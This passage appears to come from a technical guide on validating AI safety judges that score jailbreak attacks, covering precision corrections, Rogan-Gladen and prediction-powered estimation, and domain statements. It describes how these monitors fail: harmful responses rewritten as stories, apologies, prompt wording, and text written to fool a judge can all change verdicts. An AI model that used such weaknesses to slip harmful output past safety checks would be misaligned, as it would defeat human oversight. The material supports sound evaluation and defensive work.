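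Schwinn and colleagues correct reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In the comparison they highlight, this moves BoN from the highest success rate to the lowest. In a constructed example of such a reversal, an attack with a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 25% has a corrected rate of 20%, which is lower than the 30% for an attack with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60%.

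This correction is rough because it removes false alarms without adding back the harmful responses that the judge missed, and it treats a request with one flagged response the same as a request with fifty. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request to raise the chance that at least one is truly harmful. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, ten flags would raise that chance from 22% to 92%. But if the model never complies with a particular request, all ten flags are false, and only reading the responses would reveal this.

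### Changes of style and author

A judge can also fail without any attack. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who hadn't seen the original labels labelled the new versions, and matched at least 99% of the original labels for every style. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. This raised its false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36, the largest increase for any judge in any of the three styles.

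The classifier also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, 7 instead of 11. It flagged 39 stories, compared with 55 of the original responses, although 50 were harmful in each set. A model that tends to answer in stories would therefore look safer than it is. ShieldGemma and WildGuard also missed more harmful responses in story form, while Llama Guard 3 raised a few more false alarms. Bullet points made little difference to any of them. With 50 harmful responses per style, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the classifier's threefold rise in misses is hard to attribute to chance.

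An apology can also change a safety judge's verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer. In one test, both responses gave the same harmful content, but one began with an apology and a refusal, so the right answer was always a tie. On a scale where 100 means the apologetic version always wins, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97. Command R scored −49, so it preferred the version without the apology.

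The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, which is closer to normal use. In that setting, adding an apology to one model's responses moved its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and the order of the responses moved it by up to 29. A judge's agreement with human raters didn't predict its resistance to these changes, which is a problem for any team that chooses a judge by human agreement alone. Panels of judges did better than single judges but were still sensitive to apologies and order. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

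Agreement may also depend on who wrote the text. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade answers to German law exams. Legal experts' marks differed widely, with three reviewers' marks for the same answer 24 points out of 100 apart on average, so the study used a substitution test. This test compares how far the judge's marks and a human reviewer's marks each fall from a reference. The judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers, with some allowance for its lower cost.

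The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written answers but none on model-written answers. All six judges tested did worse on model-written answers, so the drop isn't specific to one company's models. However, the sample is very small, with only 15 fully model-written answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the main judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Even its pass on human-written answers is uncertain. Still, safety judges almost always score text from models, so validating them on human-written examples is a risk with no obvious benefit.

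Text written to fool a judge can reduce its agreement with people far more than an accidental change of style, so a domain statement should exclude such text unless the validation covered it.

### Does the judge follow the written policy?

Editing the policy in a judge's prompt may not change its verdicts as much as the new policy requires. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, mostly on users' requests rather than models' responses. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a harm category unsafe, even a question about where to find support for self-harm. On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average.

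Deleting the standard policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. The judges' developers probably trained them on similar rules, so a judge can score well under the standard policy without using its text.

Most judges made no mistakes when Alloula and colleagues gave them a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so their trouble with the altered safety rules wasn't simply a failure to understand new rules. When the researchers kept the altered rules but called the two classes "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still too few. Safety training seems to give many judges a fixed idea of "unsafe" that the prompt only partly overrides.

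In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) got what looks like the opposite result. They gave four judges transcripts of AI agents at work and switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

Both results can be right. The lenient policy covered the same risks and only required a violation to be clearer or more serious, which conflicts less with safety training than a rule that self-harm is safe. Weng and colleagues also chose many borderline cases. Strict and lenient human labels differed on half of the 300 transcripts in their main sample, compared with about 10% in the source benchmark. The direction of the changes also doesn't show that the judges changed their verdicts on the right transcripts.

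Weng and colleagues also rewrote policies without changing their meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and had three annotators confirm that each kind of rewrite was equivalent. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt runs twice. For a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Because wording alone can change verdicts, a domain statement should include the exact policy text the judge received.

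A team can check whether its judge follows a new policy by having people relabel some responses under the new policy and measuring the judge's accuracy separately on those whose labels changed. Overall accuracy can stay high even when the judge ignores the new policy. For example, if a judge were right about all 100 responses under the old policy and the new policy changed 15 of the labels, a judge that ignored the change would still be 85% accurate, but it would be wrong about all 15 responses whose labels changed.

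Judges use information better when it doesn't conflict with their training. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. The domain statement of a judge for current events or online slang should therefore include a date and note any explanations the pipeline adds.

### Testing for these failures

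*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) automated many of these checks. The open-source software takes a benchmark and a judge, and uses language models to create altered responses. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered response before the software compares the judge's verdicts with the expected ones.

| Test | What the software changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
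| Label flip | Rewrites the response so that its correct label changes | Verdict changes |
| Format | Adds or removes blank lines, spaces or indentation | Verdict stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording but not the meaning | Verdict stays the same |
| Length | Makes the response longer or shorter with the same content | Verdict stays the same |
| Repetition | Nothing | Verdict stays the same |
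| Rating scale | Writes new responses for each level of the scale | Score matches the intended level |
| Agent transcripts | Edits an agent's messages to break or satisfy the rubric | Verdict matches the edit |

Dev and colleagues tested four judges, and none was reliable on all four benchmarks. In the agent tests, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 transcripts edited to break the rubric, while GPT-4o missed 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts edited to satisfy it. These differences come from two or three transcripts each, so they are a weak basis for ranking the judges. Dev and colleagues conclude that a judge's performance on single answers doesn't carry over to agent transcripts, which is a good reason to validate it on each separately.

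Dev and colleagues suggest that layout changes cause more failures than changes of meaning, but their score is the share of verdicts that match the expected label. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict before and after a layout change therefore fails the test, even though the layout had no effect. On HarmBench, the judges averaged only 68% on exact copies of the responses and between 50% and 62% on the three formatting tests, so much of the apparent sensitivity to formatting could be ordinary error. On another benchmark, FORTRESS, the judges did better on the formatting tests than on the paraphrases. A team using the software should compare each verdict with the judge's verdict on the original response as well as with the label.

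### Writing the domain statement

Eiras and colleagues call for "clearer applicability domains" for safety judges. A list of input ranges describes much of a cosmological surrogate's domain. The nearest equivalent for a judge is a list of the kinds of response that people have labelled, with the judge's errors on each kind.

Consider a constructed judge that a company uses to compare three of its chatbots. Its domain statement might begin like this:

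| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Consumer harm policy, revision 4, with the exact text attached. Human raters used the same revision |
| Harm categories | Fraud and harassment. Not financial advice |
| Languages | English and French, with slang up to June 2026 |
| Response format and length | Ordinary prose and lists, 20 to 800 words. No code or stories |
| Single answers or agent transcripts | Single answers only |
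| Attack families | Direct requests, and requests rewritten by another language model, with one response per request |
| Judged models sampled | Three chatbots, listed by exact version |
| Permitted use | Comparing the three chatbots' rates of harmful responses. Not for attacks with many attempts, for training, or for approving a release without human review |

It is sensible to exclude financial advice from the judge's stated domain. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found judges unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harm such as violence. Good results on threats of violence would therefore be weak evidence that a judge can recognize dangerous investment advice.

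The rest of the statement gives the measured errors. Before labelling, the company decides to accept a slice only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 70% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. These limits are also invented for the example. A real team should choose them based on how much error is acceptable for its decision.

| Slice | Harmful responses caught | Lower limit | Harmless responses passed | Lower limit | In domain? |
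|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct requests | 92 of 100 | 85% | 196 of 200 | 95% | Yes |
| English, rewritten requests | 81 of 100 | 72% | 186 of 200 | 89% | Yes |
| French, direct requests | 44 of 50 | 76% | 95 of 100 | 89% | Yes |
| French, rewritten requests | 12 of 20 | 39% | 33 of 40 | 68% | No |

Across all four slices, the judge caught 229 of 270 harmful responses, or 85%. Someone who saw only that figure might use the judge on rewritten French requests, where it caught 60% of a very small sample. Separate breakdowns by language and by type of request wouldn't fully reveal this weakness, because it comes from the combination of the two. Schwinn and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between attacks and models.

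Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Two harm categories, two languages, two types of request and three chatbots make 24 slices. At StrongREJECT's human grading cost of $1.84 per label, labelling 100 harmful responses in each slice would cost about $4,400. The total would be several times higher, because raters have to read many harmless responses to find the harmful ones. The company in the constructed example has therefore pooled its chatbots and harm categories, and it should say so in its statement. If it later finds that one chatbot's responses are much harder to judge, it will have to split the slices again.

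Weng and colleagues propose a related document called a Judge Card. It records the model snapshot, output format, parsing rule, number of reruns and audit date, and reports how verdicts respond to harmless rewrites and real policy changes. These details would be useful in a domain statement. The card also combines its results into a single Policy Invariance Score, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.70 for their judges on the same benchmark. The separate figures are more useful than this score, because it depends on weights that Weng and colleagues chose and doesn't show whether the judge works on French fraud requests.

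### Checking responses during use

The easiest check is whether a response belongs to an accepted slice. Software already records which model produced it, which attack the evaluator used and whether it is part of an agent transcript. It can also count the words and detect the language. Harm category is harder to determine because it may need another classifier, which would make its own errors, and style is harder still. A 400-word English story passes every simple check, yet Eiras and colleagues' results suggest that it could be much harder to judge than an ordinary answer.

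A second judge can find some of the remaining problems. Schwinn and colleagues measure agreement among several judges with a concordance score. If a share p of the judges flag a response, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score is 1 when all judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores only 0.19. A low score is a good reason to ask a person. A high score is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because on several requests the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. The surrogate ensembles described earlier had the same weakness.

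Spot labels can catch errors that all the judges share. A team takes a random sample from each slice and has people label it without seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample has to include responses the judge passed, because a sample of flagged responses contains none of its misses. Suppose people read 60 passed responses and find no harmful ones. By the 3/n approximation, up to about 5% of all passed responses could still be harmful. If the judge passed 10,000 responses, about 500 of them could be misses, so a clean sample of 60 can't rule out rare failures.

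When a response is outside the domain, the judge can *abstain*, or return no verdict. Weng and colleagues cite Trust or Escalate, a method with provable guarantees in which judges abstain when their confidence is low. Such guarantees rely on new responses resembling those used to set the confidence threshold. A judge can be very confident about an unfamiliar kind of response, so low confidence shouldn't be the only reason to abstain.

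Abstentions also affect the headline score. In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 responses, the judge abstains on 150 that are outside its domain and flags 85 of the other 850 as harmful. The harmful response rate is 10% if the 150 are excluded. The rate over all 1,000 responses could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the 150 is harmful, to 23.5%, if all of them are. This range doesn't account for the judge's errors on the other 850. An attack that pushes more responses outside the domain widens the range, and excluding those responses from the score could make the model look safer.

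Having people label all 150 responses would cost $276 at StrongREJECT's rate and remove this uncertainty, apart from the raters' own errors. If that is too expensive, the team can have people label a random sample and use it to estimate the rest. If nobody can label them, the team should report the range and the number of abstentions. It can also publish the judge's verdicts on these responses, marked as unvalidated and excluded from the main score. These verdicts may help researchers find responses worth reading, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe.

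### Should benchmarks drop the hard cases?

Schwinn and colleagues also suggest using requests that judges can handle. They ranked their 100 HarmBench requests by the judges' average accuracy and kept the 41 with the highest accuracy as *ReliableBench*. This raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% according to their text, although a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%.

Even 70% would be low for a benchmark called reliable. Part of the gain is probably luck, because Schwinn and colleagues seem to have used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement. If all 100 requests were equally hard, and a judge had a true accuracy of 57% on each, some requests would still score better than others by chance. With 27 labelled responses per request, about the average in the balanced dataset, the best 41 requests would average about 66%. Averaging over four judges would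 reduce this effect, but less if they made the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues show that the improvement holds across their attacks and models, but a convincing test would need new labels.

The more serious objection is that the hard cases may be the important ones. Schwinn and colleagues themselves warn that safety evaluations may favour harms that are easy to classify and overlook subtler or more serious ones. They say propaganda, for example, may be harder to detect than explicit violence. A benchmark that drops requests that are hard to judge builds this bias into its score. A developer could improve the score by fixing obvious failures while the model continued to write persuasive propaganda.

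ReliableBench is still reasonable for some research. In a test of whether a new version of GCG beats the old one, requests with nearly random verdicts mostly add noise. Removing them makes sense, but the result then applies only to the kinds of request that remain. For a claim about a model's overall safety, it is better to keep the full benchmark and use the judge only for cases within its domain. People score the other cases, and the report gives the two sets of results separately.

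Having people grade the responses to requests that a benchmark leaves out is often affordable. ReliableBench leaves out 59 requests. One response to each request from each of Schwinn and colleagues' 20 pairings of attack and model makes 1,180 responses, which would cost about $2,200 to grade at StrongREJECT's rate. With 10,000 attempts per request, a single pairing would cost over $1 million, so people would have to grade a sample instead, and the result would have a wider margin of error.

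Some requests may be hard for judges because they are hard for people too. If careful raters split evenly on whether an essay is propaganda, there is no reliable label for a judge to match, and collecting more ratings will only measure the split more precisely. The team should report that disagreement and ask whoever wrote the policy to decide what it means.

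## How is a judge calibrated, and how do its errors enter the reported score?

A domain statement lists a judge's error rates on each kind of response. An evaluator can also use those rates to estimate how many responses are actually harmful, which may be far from the number the judge flagged. Researchers call this calibration, a word they also use for two other things.

### Three meanings of calibration

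Calibration can mean comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels, and perhaps changing its prompt or threshold until they agree more often.

Calibration can also mean that a judge's probabilities match frequencies. If a judge gives each of 100 responses a 0.8 probability of being harmful, about 80 of them should be harmful. Whether this holds depends on the share of harmful responses in the set. Suppose a judge's probabilities are accurate on a set where 45% of responses are harmful. If only 10% are harmful in a new set, and the scores within the harmful and harmless groups are distributed as before, about 35% of the responses scored 0.8 will be harmful. In a related method, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to choose how uncertain a judge must be before it abstains, so that the error rate among its remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit.

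The third meaning of calibration is correcting an aggregate score, which changes the estimate of the overall rate but leaves each verdict as it was. A judge can be wrong about many responses and still support a good estimate, as long as its error rates are well known.

### Four judges on the same responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 HarmBench responses. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt. Gao reports precision and recall (also called sensitivity), but the published figures also imply that 270 responses were harmful and 326 harmless, which is enough to calculate specificity and the attack success rate. The implied harmful share of 45% matches the one *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports for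 HarmBench's human-labelled responses.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 6% | 99% | 3% |

The measured success rate of the same attacks is 3% or 53% depending on the judge. Gao concludes that trained classifiers flag too much and prompted judges miss too much. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one classifier and three prompted models, which have at most a few billion parameters each and all use the same untuned prompt. Larger prompted judges may do much better. The responses also come from the set that HarmBench created to validate this same classifier.

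Gao recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did. For the classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B the rate stays at 8%, because that judge's problem is that it misses harmful responses, which precision does not count. Precision also changes with the share of harmful responses. If only 10% of a new set were harmful and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 24%, and multiplying by the old precision of 0.835 would give 20%, twice the true rate.

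### Correcting the flagged rate

A better correction uses sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common harm is, provided that the harmful and harmless responses themselves are of the same kinds as before. The judge's flags consist of harmful responses it caught and harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

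flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

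In a constructed example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 30% of responses. The corrected rate of harmful responses is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 143 are harmful. The judge flags 129 of them and 171 of the 857 harmless ones, so most of its 300 flags are false alarms.

This judge's raw score is correct only when 67% of responses are harmful, because at that rate its misses and false alarms cancel. At lower rates, it overstates harm. Safety evaluations of deployed models usually involve much lower rates, so false alarms affect the score more than misses do.

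Suppose the team reuses these error rates for a new model, but the judge's specificity on that model is actually 0.75. The same 30% flagged rate then corresponds to a harm rate of 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. The team's estimate is almost twice that because the specificity it used is five points too high.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. With a specificity of 0.80, for example, a flagged rate of 18% gives a corrected rate of −2.9%. Lee and colleagues truncate their intervals at 0 and 1. But if the result is well below zero, the judge has flagged fewer responses than false alarms alone should have produced, so the team should doubt its estimates of the judge's error rates before it reports a rate of zero.

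### How many human labels does it take?

A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of n responses that the judge flags, t is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses.

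Suppose the judge in the constructed example scored 1,000 responses, and the team had 100 calibration labels of each kind. The flagged rate would be 30%, with a 95% margin of 2.8 percentage points, and the corrected rate would be 14.3%, with a margin of 10.5 points. Running the judge on a million responses would reduce the corrected rate's margin only to 9.7 points, while collecting ten times as many calibration labels, still with 1,000 responses, would reduce it to 5.1.

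Nearly all the calibration uncertainty comes from specificity, because most of the responses are harmless. Dividing the same 200 labels between 178 harmless and 22 harmful responses would reduce the margin from 10.5 to 8.6 points. Lee and colleagues provide an algorithm that labels a small pilot set and then chooses how to divide the labels between the two classes.

Choosing which responses to label based on the judge's verdicts can distort the corrected rate. Harmful responses are rare, so a team might label 100 flagged and 100 passed responses to find more of them. In the constructed example, about 43 of the flagged responses and 2 of the passed ones would be harmful. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 63%, which lead to an impossible corrected rate of −12%. Because the team sampled 100 of 300 flagged responses and 100 of 700 passed ones, it can fix this by counting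 each flagged label three times and each passed label seven times.

Published advice on calibration-set size can be too optimistic. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge gives a positive verdict on 30% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. But their own formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 positive and 100 negative labels, and needs about 180 of each to get below 0.1. Even these widths are this small only because the corrected rate is zero in this case, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, their 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

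Calibration uncertainty matters most when a team must show that a failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a flagged rate, then lower that rate to allow for sampling error in both the evaluation and the calibration set. In a constructed example with the same judge and a 10% limit, a model exactly at the limit would have 0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27% of its responses flagged. With 10,000 judged responses, 100 calibration labels each for failures and non-failures, and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 21.0% of its responses.

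The judge would flag 20% of a perfectly safe model's responses, so this test is very hard to pass. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1.4% would fail it about half the time. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model would need a true failure rate of 9.0% to fail that often. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". In this example the team would do better without the judge, because if people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses, the model could pass with an observed failure rate of up to 6.5%.

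### When the correction becomes unstable

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. As J shrinks, the correction magnifies errors in the flagged rate and in the calibration estimates.

Gao's smallest judge has a J of about 0.05. If it flagged 3% of 1,000 new responses, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point on that rate but about 20 points on the corrected rate, before allowing for calibration error. Its specificity estimate also rests on only 2 false alarms among 326 harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, with a J of 0.81, has no such problem on this dataset.

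*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when two models share one calibration set. Fiedler used judges to grade answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

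The algebra explains why the correction made things worse. If both models use the same sensitivity and specificity, the specificity terms cancel when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

difference in corrected rates = difference in flagged rates / J

As long as J is positive, a shared correction cannot change which model comes out ahead; it only makes the gap look larger. A team that suspects its judge of favouring one model therefore needs separate labels for each model. When Fiedler corrected each model with its own labels, the false certainty disappeared, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The equation holds for any yes-or-no judge, but his data are exam answers, so they don't show how often safety judges differ this much between models.

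### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a random sample and subtracts the difference, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In a constructed example, a team has 10,500 responses and asks people to label 500 chosen at random.

1. The judge scores the 10,000 unlabelled responses and flags 30%.
2. It also scores the 500 labelled ones and flags 160 of them, or 32%.
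3. People find 75 of the 500 harmful, or 15%, so the judge's rate is 17 points too high on this sample.
4. The team subtracts 17 points from 30%, for an estimate of 13%.

The result is also the human rate of 15% plus the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets, which is 30% − 32%, or −2 points. A refinement called *PPI++* multiplies this difference by a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled set + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled set − flagged rate on labelled set)

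With λ = 1 the estimator is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. Here the best λ is about 0.4 and the estimate is 14.2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table shows what these formulas give for the same constructed judge, assuming a true rate of 14.3%, 500 random human labels and 10,000 other responses.

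| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.0 |
| PPI | 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 2.6 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But here both do worse than ignoring the judge, and even PPI++ does only half a point better than ignoring it.

Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction takes fewer human labels than using human labels alone. The judge has to be more accurate when harmful responses are rarer. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the responses are harmful, 93% when 10% are, and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

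One important advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that its calibration set can have a different share of harmful responses from the evaluation set. Suppose the team reuses an old calibration set in which half of the responses are harmful. The judge flags 55% of that set, only 5 points more than the human rate, so PPI would correct a flagged rate of 30% to 25%, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 14.3%. Fiedler shows that setting λ to 1/J makes PPI++ work here too, but this turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the same instability.

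Reusing old labels in this way assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is harmful. The differences between attacks, styles and judged models described earlier are strong evidence against this. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. This helps only if the team knows which groups matter and has enough labels in each.

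For a single evaluation, the best choice is usually PPI++ with fresh labels on a random sample of the responses being scored. If no fresh labels are available, a Rogan-Gladen estimate is better than the raw rate when J is high and the old responses resemble the new ones. PPI++ estimates can still be far off when the judge is bad. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated the 4.8-point gap between them at 14.9 points.

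### Human disagreement as a ceiling

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that raters either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements.

Suppose each rater independently gives the right label 90% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with any single rater only 90% of the time, and two raters would agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge that agrees with a single rater on 85% of responses therefore does better than a second rater would. The majority of three such raters is right 97% of the time, so a perfect judge should agree with Gao's majority labels more often than with one rater's. But if the policy is unclear and all three raters misread it in the same way, extra raters don't help.

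Errors in the human labels also affect the corrected score. In another constructed example, 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and raters mislabel 5% of each kind. They label 140 responses as harmful, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. A perfect judge flags exactly the 100 harmful responses, but measured against these labels, its sensitivity appears to be 68% and its specificity 99.4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then changes the judge's correct estimate of 10% to 14%. PPI also gives 14%, because both methods estimate the share of responses the raters would have labelled harmful if they had labelled all of them, mistakes included.

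When raters disagree because the policy allows more than one reading, Lee and colleagues suggest defining the target as a distribution of human judgments. A team could, for example, estimate the average share of raters who would call a response harmful. PPI can estimate this directly if the team replaces each yes-or-no label with the share of raters who voted yes.

### Testing the judge as a measuring instrument

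Item response theory, which Spagliardi and colleagues used to predict benchmark scores, can also describe a judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, give each response a hidden quality θ and treat each wording of the judge's prompt like a question in an exam. The probability that the judge gives a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

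The parameter α sets how sharply scores respond to quality, and βₖ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. Suppose α is 2 and a typo in the prompt raises β₄ from 1.0 to 1.5. The chance that a response with θ = 1.2 scores 4 or more then falls from 60% to 35%, although its quality is the same.

Choi and colleagues ran seven judges with an original prompt and three versions altered with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They apply two criteria to a judge before comparing it with people. The spread of estimated quality within each score should vary by less than 10% between prompt versions, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should come from real differences between responses rather than estimation error.

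No judge met both standards on every task. When judging the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a variation of 6% and GPT-4o-mini had 60%. On image tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash easily passed the 70% test, but its variation was 100% or more, so its answers were precise but depended heavily on the prompt's wording. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning often helped. For example, they cut GPT-4o's variation from 28% to 1% when it judged the naturalness of dialogue.

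The comparison with people is less convincing. One measure compares how widely the judge and the human raters spread their quality estimates, and the other compares the overall distributions of those estimates. Neither compares the estimates response by response, so a judge that ranked every response in the opposite order to people could score perfectly on both. Choi and colleagues also report ordinary correlations, which would expose such a judge, but these were only 0.2 to 0.5 on text tasks and close to zero on image tasks.

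None of their tasks concerns safety. The method could still be useful for a judge that rates harm on a scale, because the first stage needs no human labels and could show that a small prompt edit has shifted the boundary between two scores. It can't show whether the boundary was in the right place before or after the edit.

### Adjusting for answer length

Some corrections target a suspected bias and use no human labels. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) therefore adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

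GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 with an average length of 1,514 characters, which is 486 below the baseline. The adjustment therefore adds 486 / 500 × 2.99 = 2.9 points, for an adjusted score of 55.0. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1,922 characters, and the adjustment raises its score from 50.9 to 51.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is 1.2 points before adjustment and 3.6 after, so two-thirds of the reported improvement comes from the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' tasks, the lead is about 16 points with or without the adjustment. These comparisons are possible because OpenAI publishes the raw scores and lengths alongside the adjusted scores.

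OpenAI estimated the slope by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. This is better than comparing answers that happened to differ in length, since those may answer different questions. But the slope depends on what a model adds when it writes more, which might be useful warnings that satisfy more criteria or might be repetition. A slope fitted on OpenAI's models may therefore be wrong for other developers' models, and the error would not be visible from the adjustment itself.

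Other developers already use OpenAI's slopes. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies them to a medical model, KMed-31B, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Before the adjustment, KMed-31B led GPT-5.6 Sol by roughly 3 points on HealthBench Hard, where the penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, so the adjustment lowers its score by about 16 points, to 25.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers average about 1,700 characters, so its score rises by about 2 points, to 41.2.

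KMed-31B would stay ahead only if the slope were below about 0.6 points per 500 characters, so a moderate error in the slope wouldn't change the order of these two models. It would change the gap between them a lot. With half the published slope, the gap would be about 7 points instead of 16.

The relationship may not be linear either. In *MDIA* (2026), a different system answered 525 HealthBench Professional questions. It averaged 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for 2,000 to 3,000, and 0.71 for 4,000 to 5,000. The questions may have differed between these groups, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length itself. But a straight line clearly fails for very short answers, because an empty answer would gain 12 points under the main HealthBench rule.

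The system's developers then told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. At HealthBench Professional's rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, this reduction adds 4.7 points to the adjusted score if the raw score stays the same. The adjustment is partly meant to encourage shorter answers, which may well be better for clinicians, but developers who know the rate can now tune length to raise their score.

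Before applying the length adjustment to a new model, a developer can run that model at several verbosity settings and fit a separate slope. If this slope differs from the original, the report should give the adjusted score under each, along with the raw score and average length. A well-fitted slope doesn't show whether the extra text was useful to a patient or clinician, so people would still need to read some of the longer answers.

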